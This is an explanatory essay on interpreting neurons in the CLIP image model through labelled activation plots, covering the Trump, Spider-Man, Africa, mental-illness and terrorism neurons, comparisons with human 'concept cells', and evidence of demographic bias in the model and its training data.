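For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%. Cammarata and colleagues thought this was consistent with a true curve detector, and attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. The faint curves that Cammarata had missed lend this some support, but the team doesn't say how much of the remaining 45% comes from images with faint curves. The 55% could reflect either a curve detector with an imperfect labeller or a neuron that also responds substantially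 to other things.

Their main argument for the weighting is that it approximates how much each activation level influences the neuron's output, and through it the rest of the network. The weighting also reduces sensitivity to errors near zero. In the invented example, lowering the weak bin's rate from 2% to 1% reduces the category's share from 4.3% to 3.3%, a much smaller change than in recall.

On the other hand, they note that strong activations may matter even more than the weighting allows. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value from each small area. They therefore considered the measure conservative, in which case 55% would understate the importance of curves. Consistent with this, Chapman and Farvardin found that zeroing the strongest activations destroyed their networks' accuracy, while zeroing the weakest did little harm.

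Weighting by activation does little to increase the share of strong activations when the tail is exponential. If a neuron's positive activations follow e^(−a/s) exactly, those above 5s make up 0.7% of the cases in which it fires and only 4% of its total activation. Weighting by the square of the activation instead would raise the category's share in the invented example from 4.3% to 13.9%. There is no obvious reason to prefer either version without knowing how later layers use the neuron.

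The average also includes activity that gives later layers no information. A neuron that output 3 for every image would have a high expected value but couldn't help distinguish one image from another. And because the ReLU turns negative activations into zeros, this weighting leaves out the left half of the CLIP plots.

Bricken and colleagues later used the same weighting for a feature that responds to Arabic script in their small language model. Arabic made up 25% of the text fragments that barely activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it above 5. Only 0.13% of the training text was Arabic. Because Arabic made up 81% of the fragments across all activation levels and also supplied most of the total activation, the choice of weighting hardly affects the conclusion here.

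### What a plot can and cannot show

Without the number of images in each bin, a conditional-probability plot can show:

- which kinds of image are common at each activation level, including among images that inhibit the neuron
- whether the mix changes between medium and strong activations, if several neighbouring bins agree
- a secondary response that the top-activating images miss, provided it is common enough to appear in a small sample.

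It cannot show:

- what share of a category activates the neuron
- how often a given activation level occurs
- that a category is absent from a large, weak bin, even if no labelled image there belongs to it
- how much any activation level affects the model's output, which takes an experiment on the model itself.

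## What did the method show about neurons for people, and what is known of Spider-Man without it?

Goh and colleagues found that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises through combinations of neurons, and that only a few public figures have a neuron of their own. These figures differ between versions of CLIP. Which people get a neuron seems to depend partly on chance, but those who appear often in the training data and provoke strong reactions are more likely to get one. Donald Trump is the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every version. The training data dates from 2019, and the team suspects that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

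### The Trump neuron

The Trump neuron in RN50-x4 responds strongly to pictures of Trump in all sorts of settings, and to effigies and caricatures of him. It also responds to his political symbols and slogans, such as "Make America Great Again" hats and references to "The Wall".

Cammarata sorted about 650 images for the labelled plot. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, which confirms what the top-activating images suggest about the top of the range.

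Very few images activate the neuron this strongly. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of all images can lie k or more standard deviations from a neuron's average, whatever the shape of the distribution. For k = 30 that is one image in 900, and the true share is probably far smaller. (The plot measures from zero and not from the average, but on this scale the two are probably close.)

The 90% figure may also be slightly too high for the whole collection, because it seems to pool several bins without weighting them by size. Suppose 85%, 95% and 100% of the images in three such bins were related to Trump. The simple average would be 93%, but if the lowest bin held 80% of all the images above 30, the next 16% and the highest 4%, the true share would be 87%. A correction of this size wouldn't change the conclusion that the neuron is highly selective for Trump at the top of its range, in the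 sense of precision.

People who worked closely with Trump, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activate the neuron more weakly. Goh and colleagues think the neuron's response to Pence helps CLIP represent him. If so, these weaker activations are more than noise. They saw the same pattern in other neurons, such as a Barack Obama neuron that responds to Michelle Obama.

### What inhibits the Trump neuron?

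The strongest negative activations came from musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, video games such as Fortnite, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and LGBT symbols such as rainbow flags.

Goh and colleagues were surprised that images related to black and gay rights consistently inhibited the neuron, but the category contained only four images. The bin size is unknown. If all four fell into one bin, the line would reach 12.5% in a bin of 32 images and 36% in a bin of 11.

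The pattern could be due to chance. Each bin holds the same number of images, so if this category had nothing to do with the neuron's activation, its images would be equally likely to land in any bin. If a quarter of the bins lay below zero, the probability that all four images would land there is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. But the team noticed the pattern only after sorting hundreds of images into several categories. With so many possible patterns to notice, the probability of finding one this striking by chance is higher than 0.4%.

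They therefore ran a second test on new images, taking the top ten Google Images results for each of "black rights" and "gay rights" without looking at the activations. These images reliably produced activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. Rainbow flags and photographs of King were consistently at −4 or below. Images with less specific symbols inhibited the neuron less, and one showing several black teenagers with raised fists was at −2.5.

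This is good evidence that the four original images were not a fluke, because the team fixed the hypothesis before measuring the new ones. If all 20 activations were negative, as the description implies, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of such images that inhibit the neuron is 84% to 100%.

However, that interval treats the 20 images as independent draws, and the top results for one search are often alike. Several may show the same flag or the same man. The team also ran no control searches. Searches for "gun rights", "protest march" and "striped flag" could have helped them check whether the neuron is inhibited by the subject of civil rights or by something that tends to accompany it, such as crowds or bright stripes. The stronger effect of King's photographs and rainbow flags fits the first explanation better, but the comparison uses very few images.

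Unlike the plot, the follow-up measures how the neuron responds to images in the category, not what share of the inhibiting images belong to it. Only four of the 650 labelled images belonged to the category, and the negative end of the range also includes music and games, so it would be a mistake to describe that end as being about civil rights.

Goh and colleagues say that CLIP's neurons tend to be most strongly inhibited by things that could be seen, very abstractly, as their opposites. King and the rainbow flag are plausible opposites of Donald Trump in this sense, but it's much less clear how Fortnite is one.

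### Starting from the person

Goh and colleagues noticed while labelling that different people activated the neuron to different degrees, so they made a second chart. For each of 11 well-known people, they searched Google Images for that person "giving a speech at a microphone", removed by hand any photographs that didn't show the face clearly, and recorded the neuron's activation for the rest. The chart gives each person's median activation in standard deviations from zero, with a range showing how much it varied between photographs.

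From lowest to highest, the order is Nelson Mandela, Martin Luther King Jr., Jeff Bezos, Steve Jobs, Adolf Hitler, Barack Obama, Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Steve Bannon, Mike Pence and Donald Trump. The team was struck by how well the responses matched an informal sense of how closely each person is associated with Trump. The order doesn't follow political agreement, since Clinton, who ran against Trump in 2016, ranks above Cruz, a senator from his own party. This makes it more likely that the neuron responds to people who often appear with Trump in pictures and captions, and less likely that his opponents as such inhibit it.

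The chart gives information about recall, which the labelled plot leaves out. Half of a person's photographs activate the neuron above the median activation for that person, so if the median for Trump is M, the neuron's recall for this kind of photograph is 50% at a threshold of M.

But the chart can't replace the plot. Suppose that half of all photographs of Pence activate the neuron between 10 and 15 standard deviations, that there are 20 such photographs in a million images, and that 1,000 images of all kinds fall in that range. Only ten of those 1,000 images would show Pence. A labeller who drew 32 of them would probably find none, and the plot then wouldn't show that Pence activates the neuron. The chart would show this clearly, but it wouldn't show what the other 990 images are.

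Image searches favour clear, typical pictures, and the team also removed any with unclear faces. Both probably raise the median for Trump. The neuron's recall may be much lower for pictures in which he is blurred, distant or partly hidden, and the chart doesn't measure its recall for caricatures, hats or his written name.

The comparison between people is fairer, because everyone is at a microphone, but the backgrounds may still differ in ways that matter. CLIP can recognize written words, and a photograph of Pence at a campaign event may well show Trump's name on the lectern. The neuron could then be responding to the name as much as to Pence. Cropping each photograph to the face would test this.

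The age of the photographs is another possible confounder, since most photographs of King are in black and white. But so are most photographs of Hitler, who ranks higher, so the lack of colour probably isn't the whole explanation. The article also doesn't give the number of photographs of each person, so it is hard to tell whether people next to each other in the ranking really differ.

Despite these problems, the two charts together support a different account of the neuron than its top-activating images do. Above 30 standard deviations, it is very selective for Trump. Below that, it responds to varying degrees to people associated with him, and certain other subjects push its activation below zero. Goh and colleagues compare a person neuron to a landscape of associations, with the person as "simply the tallest peak".

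### What do we know about the Spider-Man neuron?

The Spider-Man neuron, which has no labelled plot, is unit 244 in the same layer of RN50-x4. Goh and colleagues report that it responds to:

- photographs of Spider-Man in costume, and of spiders
- comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and spider-themed icons
- images of the word "spider", and of some other words
- Peter Parker, who is Spider-Man's secret identity
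- heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films.

They contrast it with unit 483 of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. That unit responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

OpenAI's announcement of the research uses the Spider-Man neuron as its main example but gives no further measurements of it. It describes the same responses to spiders, the word "spider" and the character, and names feature visualisation and top-activating images as tools for studying activations. OpenAI also added text feature visualisations to its Microscope catalogue for every neuron in the model. All of these concern what activates a neuron most.

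This evidence does show that one neuron can respond strongly to photographs, drawings and text on related subjects. A photograph of a tarantula, a drawing of a masked man and the printed word "spider" share almost no shapes or colours, so a simple visual pattern can't explain all three responses.

We don't know what activates the neuron moderately. It could be less typical pictures of Spider-Man, ordinary spiders, other superheroes, or people in red and blue clothes. We also don't know what inhibits it, or what share of Spider-Man pictures activates it at all.

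### The comparison with the "Halle Berry" neuron

Goh and colleagues present the Spider-Man neuron as a counterpart to a famous neuron in the human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded neurons in eight patients with severe epilepsy (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes to find where their seizures began. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

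Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers checked which pictures had activated at least one neuron. Later, usually on the same day, they showed three to eight different pictures of the subject of each of those pictures, along with some unrelated ones, an average of 89 pictures in total. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each, in random order.

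They counted the electrical spikes that each unit fired between 0.3 and 1 second after a picture appeared. (A unit is either one neuron or a few neighbouring ones that the electrode couldn't separate.) A response had to consist of at least two spikes and exceed the average baseline by five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and those 132 responded to an average of 2.8% of the pictures.

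One neuron in the right hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played.

To measure selectivity, the researchers gradually lowered a threshold on the unit's response. At each threshold they calculated the hit rate, which is the share of the person's pictures above it, and the false positive rate, which is the share of all other pictures above it. Plotting one against the other gives a curve known as the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The area under the curve has a simple meaning:

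AUC = P(r_c > r_o) + ½ P(r_c = r_o),

where r_c is the response to a random picture of the person and r_o is the response to a random picture of anything else. An area of 1 means that every picture of the person produces a stronger response than every other picture, and 0.5 is what we would expect if the person made no difference. For the Halle Berry neuron it was 0.99.

The researchers then drew 99 random sets of pictures, each the same size as the set for the person, and calculated the area for each. A unit counted as "invariant" only if the real area exceeded all 99. If the person made no difference, a unit would pass about once in 100 tries. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed.

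This measure of selectivity differs from precision and recall at a single threshold, and it doesn't depend on how common the person's pictures are. A unit can therefore have an area close to 1 and still have low precision in a realistic collection. For example, a unit that responds to every picture of Berry and to 1% of all others would have an area of 0.995. In a test with 88 pictures, seven of them of Berry, about 90% of the pictures that activate the unit would show Berry. In a collection of a million pictures with 100 of Berry, only about 1% would.

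The 2005 study provides better evidence about selectivity than we have for the Spider-Man neuron, unit 244. Quian Quiroga and colleagues chose the pictures for a session and then measured the response to all of them, including those that didn't activate the neuron. Some of these were similar to pictures that did. The Halle Berry neuron didn't respond to other drawings or to images of Catwoman that weren't of Berry, so neither the style nor the costume was enough to activate it. The published account of unit 244 describes what activates it, but doesn't report any similar images that failed to.

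However, 90 pictures are very few, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each neuron represents only one thing. Some of their units responded to two people. They also argued that if about an hour of testing is enough to find a picture that activates a neuron, the neuron probably responds to other things that nobody tried.

In 2006, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, put numbers on this argument. Let α be the share of all the things a person knows that activate a given neuron. If we start with no idea of α and the neuron responds to s out of S pictures, the probability density for α is

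f(α) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × α^s × (1 − α)^(S − s),

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. If the neuron responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of α is 1%. For someone who can recognise 20,000 things, that would be 200 things, even though the neuron looked perfectly selective in the test. From recordings of 1,425 units, which included many that responded to nothing, Waydo and colleagues estimated an average α of 0.54%. They calculated that this would be between 50 and 150 things per neuron, if people can recognise between 10,000 and 30,000.

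A patient can look at pictures for perhaps half an hour at a time, but anyone with CLIP's weights can record unit 244's response to millions of images. The unit's middle range is uncertain because of a lack of labelling, not because its responses are hard to measure.

### Do brain neurons also have a graded range?

The Trump plot suggests a possible difference between CLIP's neurons and those in the brain. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed six patients three pictures of each person, the person's written name and a recording of the name. They repeated each stimulus 30 times to compare response strengths properly. When two pictures of the same person both activated a neuron, the response strengths differed significantly in only 20% of cases. They describe the responses as nearly binary, meaning that a picture activates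 the neuron either almost fully or hardly at all.

*Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) found that when a brain neuron responds to more than one person or place, those people or places are usually related. According to *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* (2018), most such neurons respond to each associated item in the same way. In CLIP, by contrast, Pence activates the Trump neuron less than Trump does.

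Neurons in the brain also seem less likely than CLIP neurons to respond to associated people. Rey and colleagues estimated that a neuron that responds to one person has about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely associated person, compared with less than 1% for an unrelated person. CLIP's Trump neuron responded to both of the close associates that Goh and colleagues name.

The contrast is less certain than it looks. A brain neuron fires only a few spikes per picture, which makes the measurements so noisy that a real but modest difference in strength could easily fail to reach significance. The CLIP measurements have no such noise, because the same image always produces the same activation.

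The associations may also differ in kind. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a recent review by Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), describes a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, two stars of the television series *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. They argue that such links reflect a person's own experience rather than a category like "the cast of *Friends*". CLIP, by contrast, has a neuron for *Friends* as a whole, which responds to Aniston. The Spider-Man neuron's response to the character's allies and enemies also looks more like a response to a topic. Goh and colleagues think of these neurons as a visual version of topic features and warn that the term "concept neurons" could lead people to read too much into them.

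Sheridan Feucht goes further in a comment in Feucht and Bau's article, calling it "a little bit weird" to treat the two kinds of neuron as analogous. CLIP has to extract high-level meaning from images to match them with captions, so it isn't surprising that it does, though it is surprising that a single neuron sometimes captures so much of that meaning. Feucht adds that the brain findings are contentious, and that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has since come to doubt this line of work.

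Researchers currently disagree about whether some neurons in the brain respond to similar appearance or to related concepts, a question that also remains open for the Spider-Man neuron. Cao and colleagues (2025) proposed that some neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala respond to faces that look alike, not to people who are conceptually related. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that Cao and colleagues showed each picture only once and counted anything two standard deviations above baseline as a response, so many of the responses could be false positives. They also point out that related people may look alike, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

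The response to text is perhaps the most impressive similarity. In the 2005 study, only 8 of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both a person and the person's name. A later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, had a higher proportion, 86 of 314 selective units, though still a minority. A response to text is less remarkable in a CLIP neuron, because reading the words in a picture often helps to identify its caption.

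There is also some evidence that CLIP resembles the brain more broadly. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compared several networks with brain scans and found that those trained on more than one kind of input, such as CLIP, matched activity in the hippocampus better than purely visual ones. But each point in such a scan averages over many neurons, so this result can't establish whether any single unit in CLIP behaves like a single neuron in the brain.

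### A plot that would settle the Spider-Man question

A reasonable design for the missing plot would divide unit 244's full pre-ReLU activation range into 12 bins of equal width and sample 60 images from each. The total of 720 images is slightly more than for the Trump neuron, and a labeller could sort them in two hours at ten seconds per image. If a label applied to 50% of the images in a bin, the margin of error would be about ±13 percentage points.

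Because the rival explanations are already known, the labeller can fix the categories in advance, which leaves less room for expectations to shape them:

- Spider-Man in costume, whether photographed or drawn
- other characters from the Spider-Man stories, including Peter Parker
- real spiders and webs
- the word "spider" or "Spider-Man" with no matching picture
- other superheroes
- red and blue clothes or objects with no superhero
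- other comics and cartoons
- anything else.

An image that fits more than one category should go into the first that applies. At least two people should sort the images independently, without seeing the activations.

The top bins will probably contain mostly Spider-Man, since that is how the neuron got its name. The middle bins would distinguish between the explanations:

| What is most common in the middle bins | What it would suggest |
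|---|---|
| Small, partial or unusual pictures of Spider-Man, and other characters from the stories | A neuron for the Spider-Man stories |
| Real spiders, webs and spider-themed text | A neuron for spiders, with Spider-Man as its strongest example |
| Batman, Superman and other heroes | A neuron for superheroes that responds most to one of them |
| Football shirts, flags and other red and blue things | A neuron that depends heavily on the costume's colours |
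| Spiders and superheroes, but nothing that links them | A polysemantic neuron whose two subjects share a name |

The last outcome is a serious possibility. Like the neuron for Philadelphia and Philip, CLIP's angel neuron seems to respond to things that share a name, since it also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map.

Readers would also need the bin counts and base rates to interpret the plot. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of spiders and 100 of Spider-Man. If 20% of the spider pictures and 50% of the Spider-Man pictures fall in one middle bin, that bin will contain 200 pictures of spiders and 50 of Spider-Man. Spider pictures would outnumber Spider-Man pictures in the bin, even though a Spider-Man picture is two and a half times as likely to land there.

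A second chart, like the one for Trump, would deal with this. It would use perhaps 100 images in each category and show the full spread of activations, not just the median. ImageNet already has several classes of spider, so those images would need no new labelling. Superman would be a particularly useful comparison because he is also a superhero in red and blue. So would Spider-Man in his black costume, which keeps the character but removes the colours. These images would play the same role as the pictures of other Catwomen in the 2005 study.

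Printed words could help show whether unit 244 responds to the spelling of "spider" or to the animal it names. Goh and colleagues found that some of CLIP's text neurons respond to a word roughly according to how many letters would have to change to turn it into a particular string. "Slider" is one letter away from "spider" but unrelated in meaning, while "tarantula" is close in meaning but spelled very differently. If "slider" activates unit 244 more than "tarantula" does, the unit's response to the word "spider" probably depends more on the letters than on the animal.

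## What did the method show about the Africa and mental-illness neurons?

For the Trump neuron, labelling the full range of activation mostly added detail to a label that was already correct based on the top-activating images. One of CLIP's Africa neurons is more troubling, because the images that activate it moderately, which are far more common, seem to have a different subject from those that activate it most.

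### Region neurons

The Africa neuron is one of what Goh and colleagues call region neurons. Each responds to many signs of one part of the world, including place names, flags, architecture, clothing, wildlife, local script, public figures and faces of the region's most common ethnicity. Many also respond to their region on a world map, even an unlabelled one, and most strongly around distinctive features such as the Gulf of Guinea for Africa. Neurons for small places, such as New York, may not respond to a world map.

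CLIP's regional neurons cover areas ranging in size from the US West Coast to the Northern Hemisphere. The Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to moose, bears and coniferous forest. Every version of CLIP the team examined has an Australia neuron, but some have no UK neuron and seem to represent the UK as part of Europe. RN50-x4 has three Africa neurons. By the team's count, about 4% of its regional neurons are for Africa, which has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. The team warns against reading too much into this gap, since combinations of neurons can still represent individual African countries.

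### How many neurons are regional?

Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of CLIP's neurons are regional. They started from the 64 neurons in RN50-x4 whose five strongest words are all geographic. This count misses neurons whose top words only imply a place, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. So they grouped the neurons by how many of their top five words were geographic, and estimated what share of each group was really regional. If n_j neurons have j geographic words in their top five, and a share r_j of them are regional, the estimate is

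Σ_j n_j r_j / 2,560, with j running from 0 to 5.

About 4% of neurons (roughly 100) counted as regional under a fairly conservative definition, and up to 8% (roughly 200) under a more liberal one. Counting any beyond the 64 clear cases was a matter of judgement.

The estimate is probably most sensitive to the group with no geographic words, because it is likely the largest. If that group had 2,000 neurons, raising its regional share from 1% to 3% would raise the estimate by 40 neurons, or 1.6 percentage points.

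Top words, like top-activating images, show only what a neuron responds to most strongly, so a neuron with five country names at the top could respond mainly to something else at moderate levels. Top words would also usually miss the "secondarily regional" neurons that Goh and colleagues found, such as an entrepreneurship neuron that responds weakly to California on a map and a cold neuron that responds to the Arctic. The 4% is therefore an estimate of the share of neurons whose strongest theme is a place, which is narrower than the share that carry geographic information.

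### The Africa plot

Cammarata labelled more than 400 images for one of the Africa neurons without seeing the activations. According to the article's main text, the strongest activations come from flags, country names and other things associated with countries, including maps, television networks, mobile phone companies and the endings of web addresses. The content of the medium activations "seems to be mostly about ethnicity".

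The images below zero on the plot show symbols of other countries, such as the British flag, along with the Tesla logo and people of non-African descent. Many of the most strongly inhibiting images show weapons, such as handguns and military vehicles. Goh and colleagues note that Ghana ranks as more peaceful than most African countries on the Global Peace Index, and suggest that the neuron may have learned an "anti-association" with weapons.

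The peace explanation is a guess made after seeing the result, and at least one other is plausible. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 376 million captioned images from the web and found that firearms and the military were among the topics most strongly associated with men perceived as Middle Eastern. If CLIP's training data had a similar pattern, a picture of a military vehicle would be evidence for a different region, and might inhibit the Africa neuron for the same reason that a British flag does. Plots for the other two Africa neurons would help distinguish these explanations. If the peace explanation is right, weapons should cause less inhibition in a neuron for a less peaceful part of the continent, whereas under the other explanation they should inhibit all three neurons about equally.

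Goh and colleagues call the difference between the Africa neuron's medium and strong activations a "regime change", in which the dominant kind of image changes. The images that activated the curve neuron more weakly, by contrast, were mostly poorer versions of those that activated it most strongly. The Africa neuron was the first they had studied closely that showed a regime change. They write in the author contributions that neurons "sometimes" have one, but the article describes only this example.

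### Why would the middle range differ from the top?

Goh and colleagues suggest this may be because ethnicity is implicit in every picture of people but gives weak evidence about the region, whereas flags are much rarer but give strong evidence when they appear.

A likelihood ratio makes this precise. For any visual cue,

LR = P(cue | the picture is about the region) / P(cue | it is not).

The odds that a picture is about the region after seeing the cue equal the prior odds times this ratio. If the cues are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. This is similar to how a neuron adds its weighted inputs.

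Take an invented collection of a million pictures, of which 5,000 are about one part of Africa:

| Cue | Pictures about the region | Other pictures | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a picture with the cue is about the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person of African appearance | 3,000 (60%) | 39,800 (4%) | 15 | 7% |
| A flag from the region | 200 (4%) | About 100 (0.01%) | 400 | 67% |

If a neuron's activation, in standard deviations from zero, were four times the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a person alone would produce about 11, a flag alone about 24, and both together about 35. Flags would fill the strong bins and people the middle ones, because pictures with people outnumber pictures with flags by more than 140 to 1. The neuron would appear to change regime even though it does the same thing throughout its range.

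In this example, 93% of the 42,800 pictures with a person of African appearance have nothing to do with the region. They could show people in Atlanta, London or São Paulo. A neuron whose activation reflected this kind of evidence would respond moderately to all of them, and most of its noticeable activations would come from pictures of people with no connection to the place it is named after.

Ethnicity isn't quite as universal a cue as Goh and colleagues suggest. Girrbach and colleagues found people who appeared large enough to classify in 108 million of their images, or 29%, and their automatic classifier detected no clear sign of ethnicity in about 45% of those. Roughly one image in six still has a visible cue, which must be far more than the share that contains the flag of any African country.

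Other explanations are possible. Flags, maps and logos often fill the whole frame, while a face may occupy a small part of it. If the plot uses the mean over grid positions, this difference in size alone would push flags towards the top. The neuron could also combine two unrelated responses of different strengths. Pasting flags of various sizes into photographs of people could test these explanations. If the neuron adds up evidence, a person and a flag together should activate it more than a flag of the same size in a picture without a person.

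Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBiaset*, ran a similar experiment on whole models that guess where a photograph was taken. One of these, GeoCLIP, matches the output of a CLIP image encoder to GPS coordinates. The researchers took 329 photographs with known locations, 47 from each of seven parts of the world, and used an image-editing model to make 28 versions of each, all with a person inserted. The versions covered seven apparent races, two genders, and clothing that was either unspecified or stereotypical of the group. Ideally, a model's guess would be the same for every version of a photograph, because the location doesn't change.

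GeoCLIP's guess was within 2,500 km of the true location for 81.9% of the original photographs, but for only 55.3% of the edited ones. Part of this drop occurs simply because the person blocks the view. By masking the same area in the original and edited photographs, and separately blurring the faces, the researchers divided the lost 26.6 percentage points roughly as follows:

- 8.5 points from hidden scenery
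- 0.7 points from accidental changes to the background
- 8.4 points from the face
- 9.0 points from the rest of the person, such as clothing and body.

For GeoCLIP and two other specialised systems, inserting a person also moved the guess into the region associated with that person's group in more than 28% of cases where the original guess was outside it. This measure doesn't subtract how often inserting someone from another group would have moved the guess there, so part of the 28% may be general disruption.

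The comparison between scenes with and without a landmark is the most relevant to the Africa neuron. When GeoCLIP had originally guessed the right region, inserting a person led it to a wrong one in 26.0% of scenes with a landmark and 33.2% of scenes without. The difference is modest, but it fits the idea that weak evidence matters more when there is little else to go on. This makes the explanation in terms of weak and strong evidence more plausible, but doesn't show that the Africa neuron works that way, because the experiment measures final guesses rather than neurons and GeoCLIP uses a different type of CLIP encoder from RN50-x4.

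### Two inconsistencies in the article

The main text calls the neuron in the plot the East Africa neuron, but according to the plot's caption, it responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Ghana is in West Africa, and the article elsewhere distinguishes a South/West Africa neuron from an East Africa one. Either the name is wrong or the text and the caption refer to different neurons. The team seems to have been unsure about the regions, since one of the three maps in the article is labelled "Central?".

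The text and the caption also differ on what activates the neuron most strongly. In the text, national symbols are at the top of the range and ethnicity is in the middle. According to the caption, the neuron fires most strongly for people of African descent as well as for African words such as country names. If people of African descent are common at the very top, the regime change is less sharp than the text suggests.

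The two descriptions may be compatible. If the neuron adds up evidence from different cues, the images that activate it most strongly should contain both, such as a football fan wrapped in a national flag. In the invented example, about 124 pictures would have both. A labeller has to put each of these in one category, and someone summarising the results could reasonably mention either the flags or the people. Alternatively, the caption may be a loose summary of everything that activates the neuron.

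We can safely conclude that at least one of RN50-x4's Africa neurons responds both to national symbols and to people's apparent ethnicity. The text and caption agree on that, and the caption doesn't contradict the claim that ethnicity dominates the medium activations. We can't safely say which part of Africa the neuron represents, or whether a person's appearance is ever enough to activate it at the highest levels. Anyone with the model's weights could settle the first question in minutes by measuring how the three neurons respond to images of written country names.

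The exact point where ethnicity gives way to flags is uncertain. With 20 bins, for instance, a share of 50% would have a margin of error of ±22 percentage points. Ethnicity is also harder to label than a flag. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people sort 648 images by perceived ethnicity, the two sorters' Cohen's kappa was 0.654, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The mental-illness neuron

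The third plot shows a neuron that Goh and colleagues describe as a "mental illness" neuron. All of its strongest activations fall under labels for negative mental states. It responds to pictures of words for distress ("depression", "anxiety", "lonely"), words connected with treatment ("therapy", "disorder") and insults ("psycho", "insane"). It responds more weakly to drugs, sad or stressed faces and the names of negative emotions. In the low-to-middle range, it represents common emotions such as sadness. Images of sport, exercise, music events, pets and travel tend to produce negative activations.

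The name therefore fits the neuron's strongest images better than its more usual ones. Someone who used moderate activations to search for pictures about mental illness would probably find many pictures of ordinary unhappiness. Even those might not show unhappy people, because the neuron responds to visual cues such as a sad expression, which doesn't establish that a person is sad or mentally ill.

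Goh and colleagues also traced which image neurons help match a picture to captions such as "I am feeling stressed". The mental-illness neuron contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and they think it helps CLIP distinguish healthy from unhealthy versions of an emotion. This supports a broader reading of the neuron than its name suggests. But their method gives each neuron a single weight per caption, which applies equally to weak and strong activations, so it can't identify which part of the activation range contributes to the match.

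The change from the top to the middle of the activation range is less abrupt here than in the Africa neuron. Sadness is similar to depression but milder, and people use the word "depressed" for both. A flag and a person's appearance are not related by degree in this way.

Both neurons respond most strongly to words or symbols and moderately to people, so they are more alike than this contrast suggests. The idea of weak and strong evidence also fits the mental-illness neuron, because a picture containing the word "therapy" leaves little doubt about its subject, while a sad face could go with many captions. The difference between their plots may come partly from the choice of categories. If the labeller had sorted the images into "text" and "faces", the mental-illness plot might have had a regime change too.

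### The terrorism and immigration neurons

Goh and colleagues report a neuron that responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". They also report an illegal immigration neuron that responds to Latin American countries. OpenAI's announcement lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism (unit 1895), an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America (unit 395), and a neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas (unit 1257). None of these neurons has a labelled plot.

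The article has a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East, while the announcement has a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism. These may well be the same unit, but they are different claims, and the evidence from words and maps can't decide between them. The middle of the range might:

| What is most common in the middle bins | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Explosions, wreckage and armed men from anywhere in the world | A terrorism neuron that also responds to one region and religion |
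| Street scenes, food, landscapes and Arabic script | A Middle East neuron, with terrorism as one of its associations |
| Ordinary people in headscarves or at prayer | A neuron that groups Muslims with violence, even in everyday pictures |

The third result would be the most worrying for anyone who uses CLIP to sort photographs of people, and a researcher who looked only at top-activating images could easily miss it.

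There is separate evidence that CLIP associates the two subjects. Goh and colleagues turned words into pictures, recorded the layer's activations for each, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. They then compared words by cosine similarity. "Terrorist" had a similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that didn't contain "terror". The subtraction is necessary because all the pictures show black text on a white background. Without it, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a similarity of about 0.98, but so much of that comes from the shared background that it is little evidence of an association.

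This comparison is better evidence of bias than the terrorism neuron's top words alone because it doesn't depend on a single neuron. But it concerns printed words and doesn't show how CLIP responds to a photograph of a Muslim family.

The association may well come from web data. Girrbach and colleagues looked at captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared in the matching images about three times as often as expected from their share of the whole dataset. People perceived as Black appeared 51% more often than expected, and people perceived as White 22% less often. How often men and women appeared with each word predicted 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in CLIP models trained on this dataset. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words studied occurred with people who weren't White. A similar dataset therefore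 contains the association, but we don't know how much of it a model learns.

### What would a bias audit based on top images miss?

An auditor who saw only the flags, maps and country names at the top of the Africa neuron's range would probably classify it as a geography neuron. In the invented example, the top 100 pictures all contain a flag, while more than 42,000 others activate the neuron moderately because of somebody's appearance. If an application used this neuron to guess where photographs came from, the auditor would have missed the behaviour that affects the most people.

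Top-activating images can also make a neuron look worse than it is. Unit 1257 might respond equally strongly to dark-skinned people and gorillas, or it might respond to dark, close-up subjects of all kinds, but most strongly to those two. Either would be a problem for photo tagging, but they would need different fixes.

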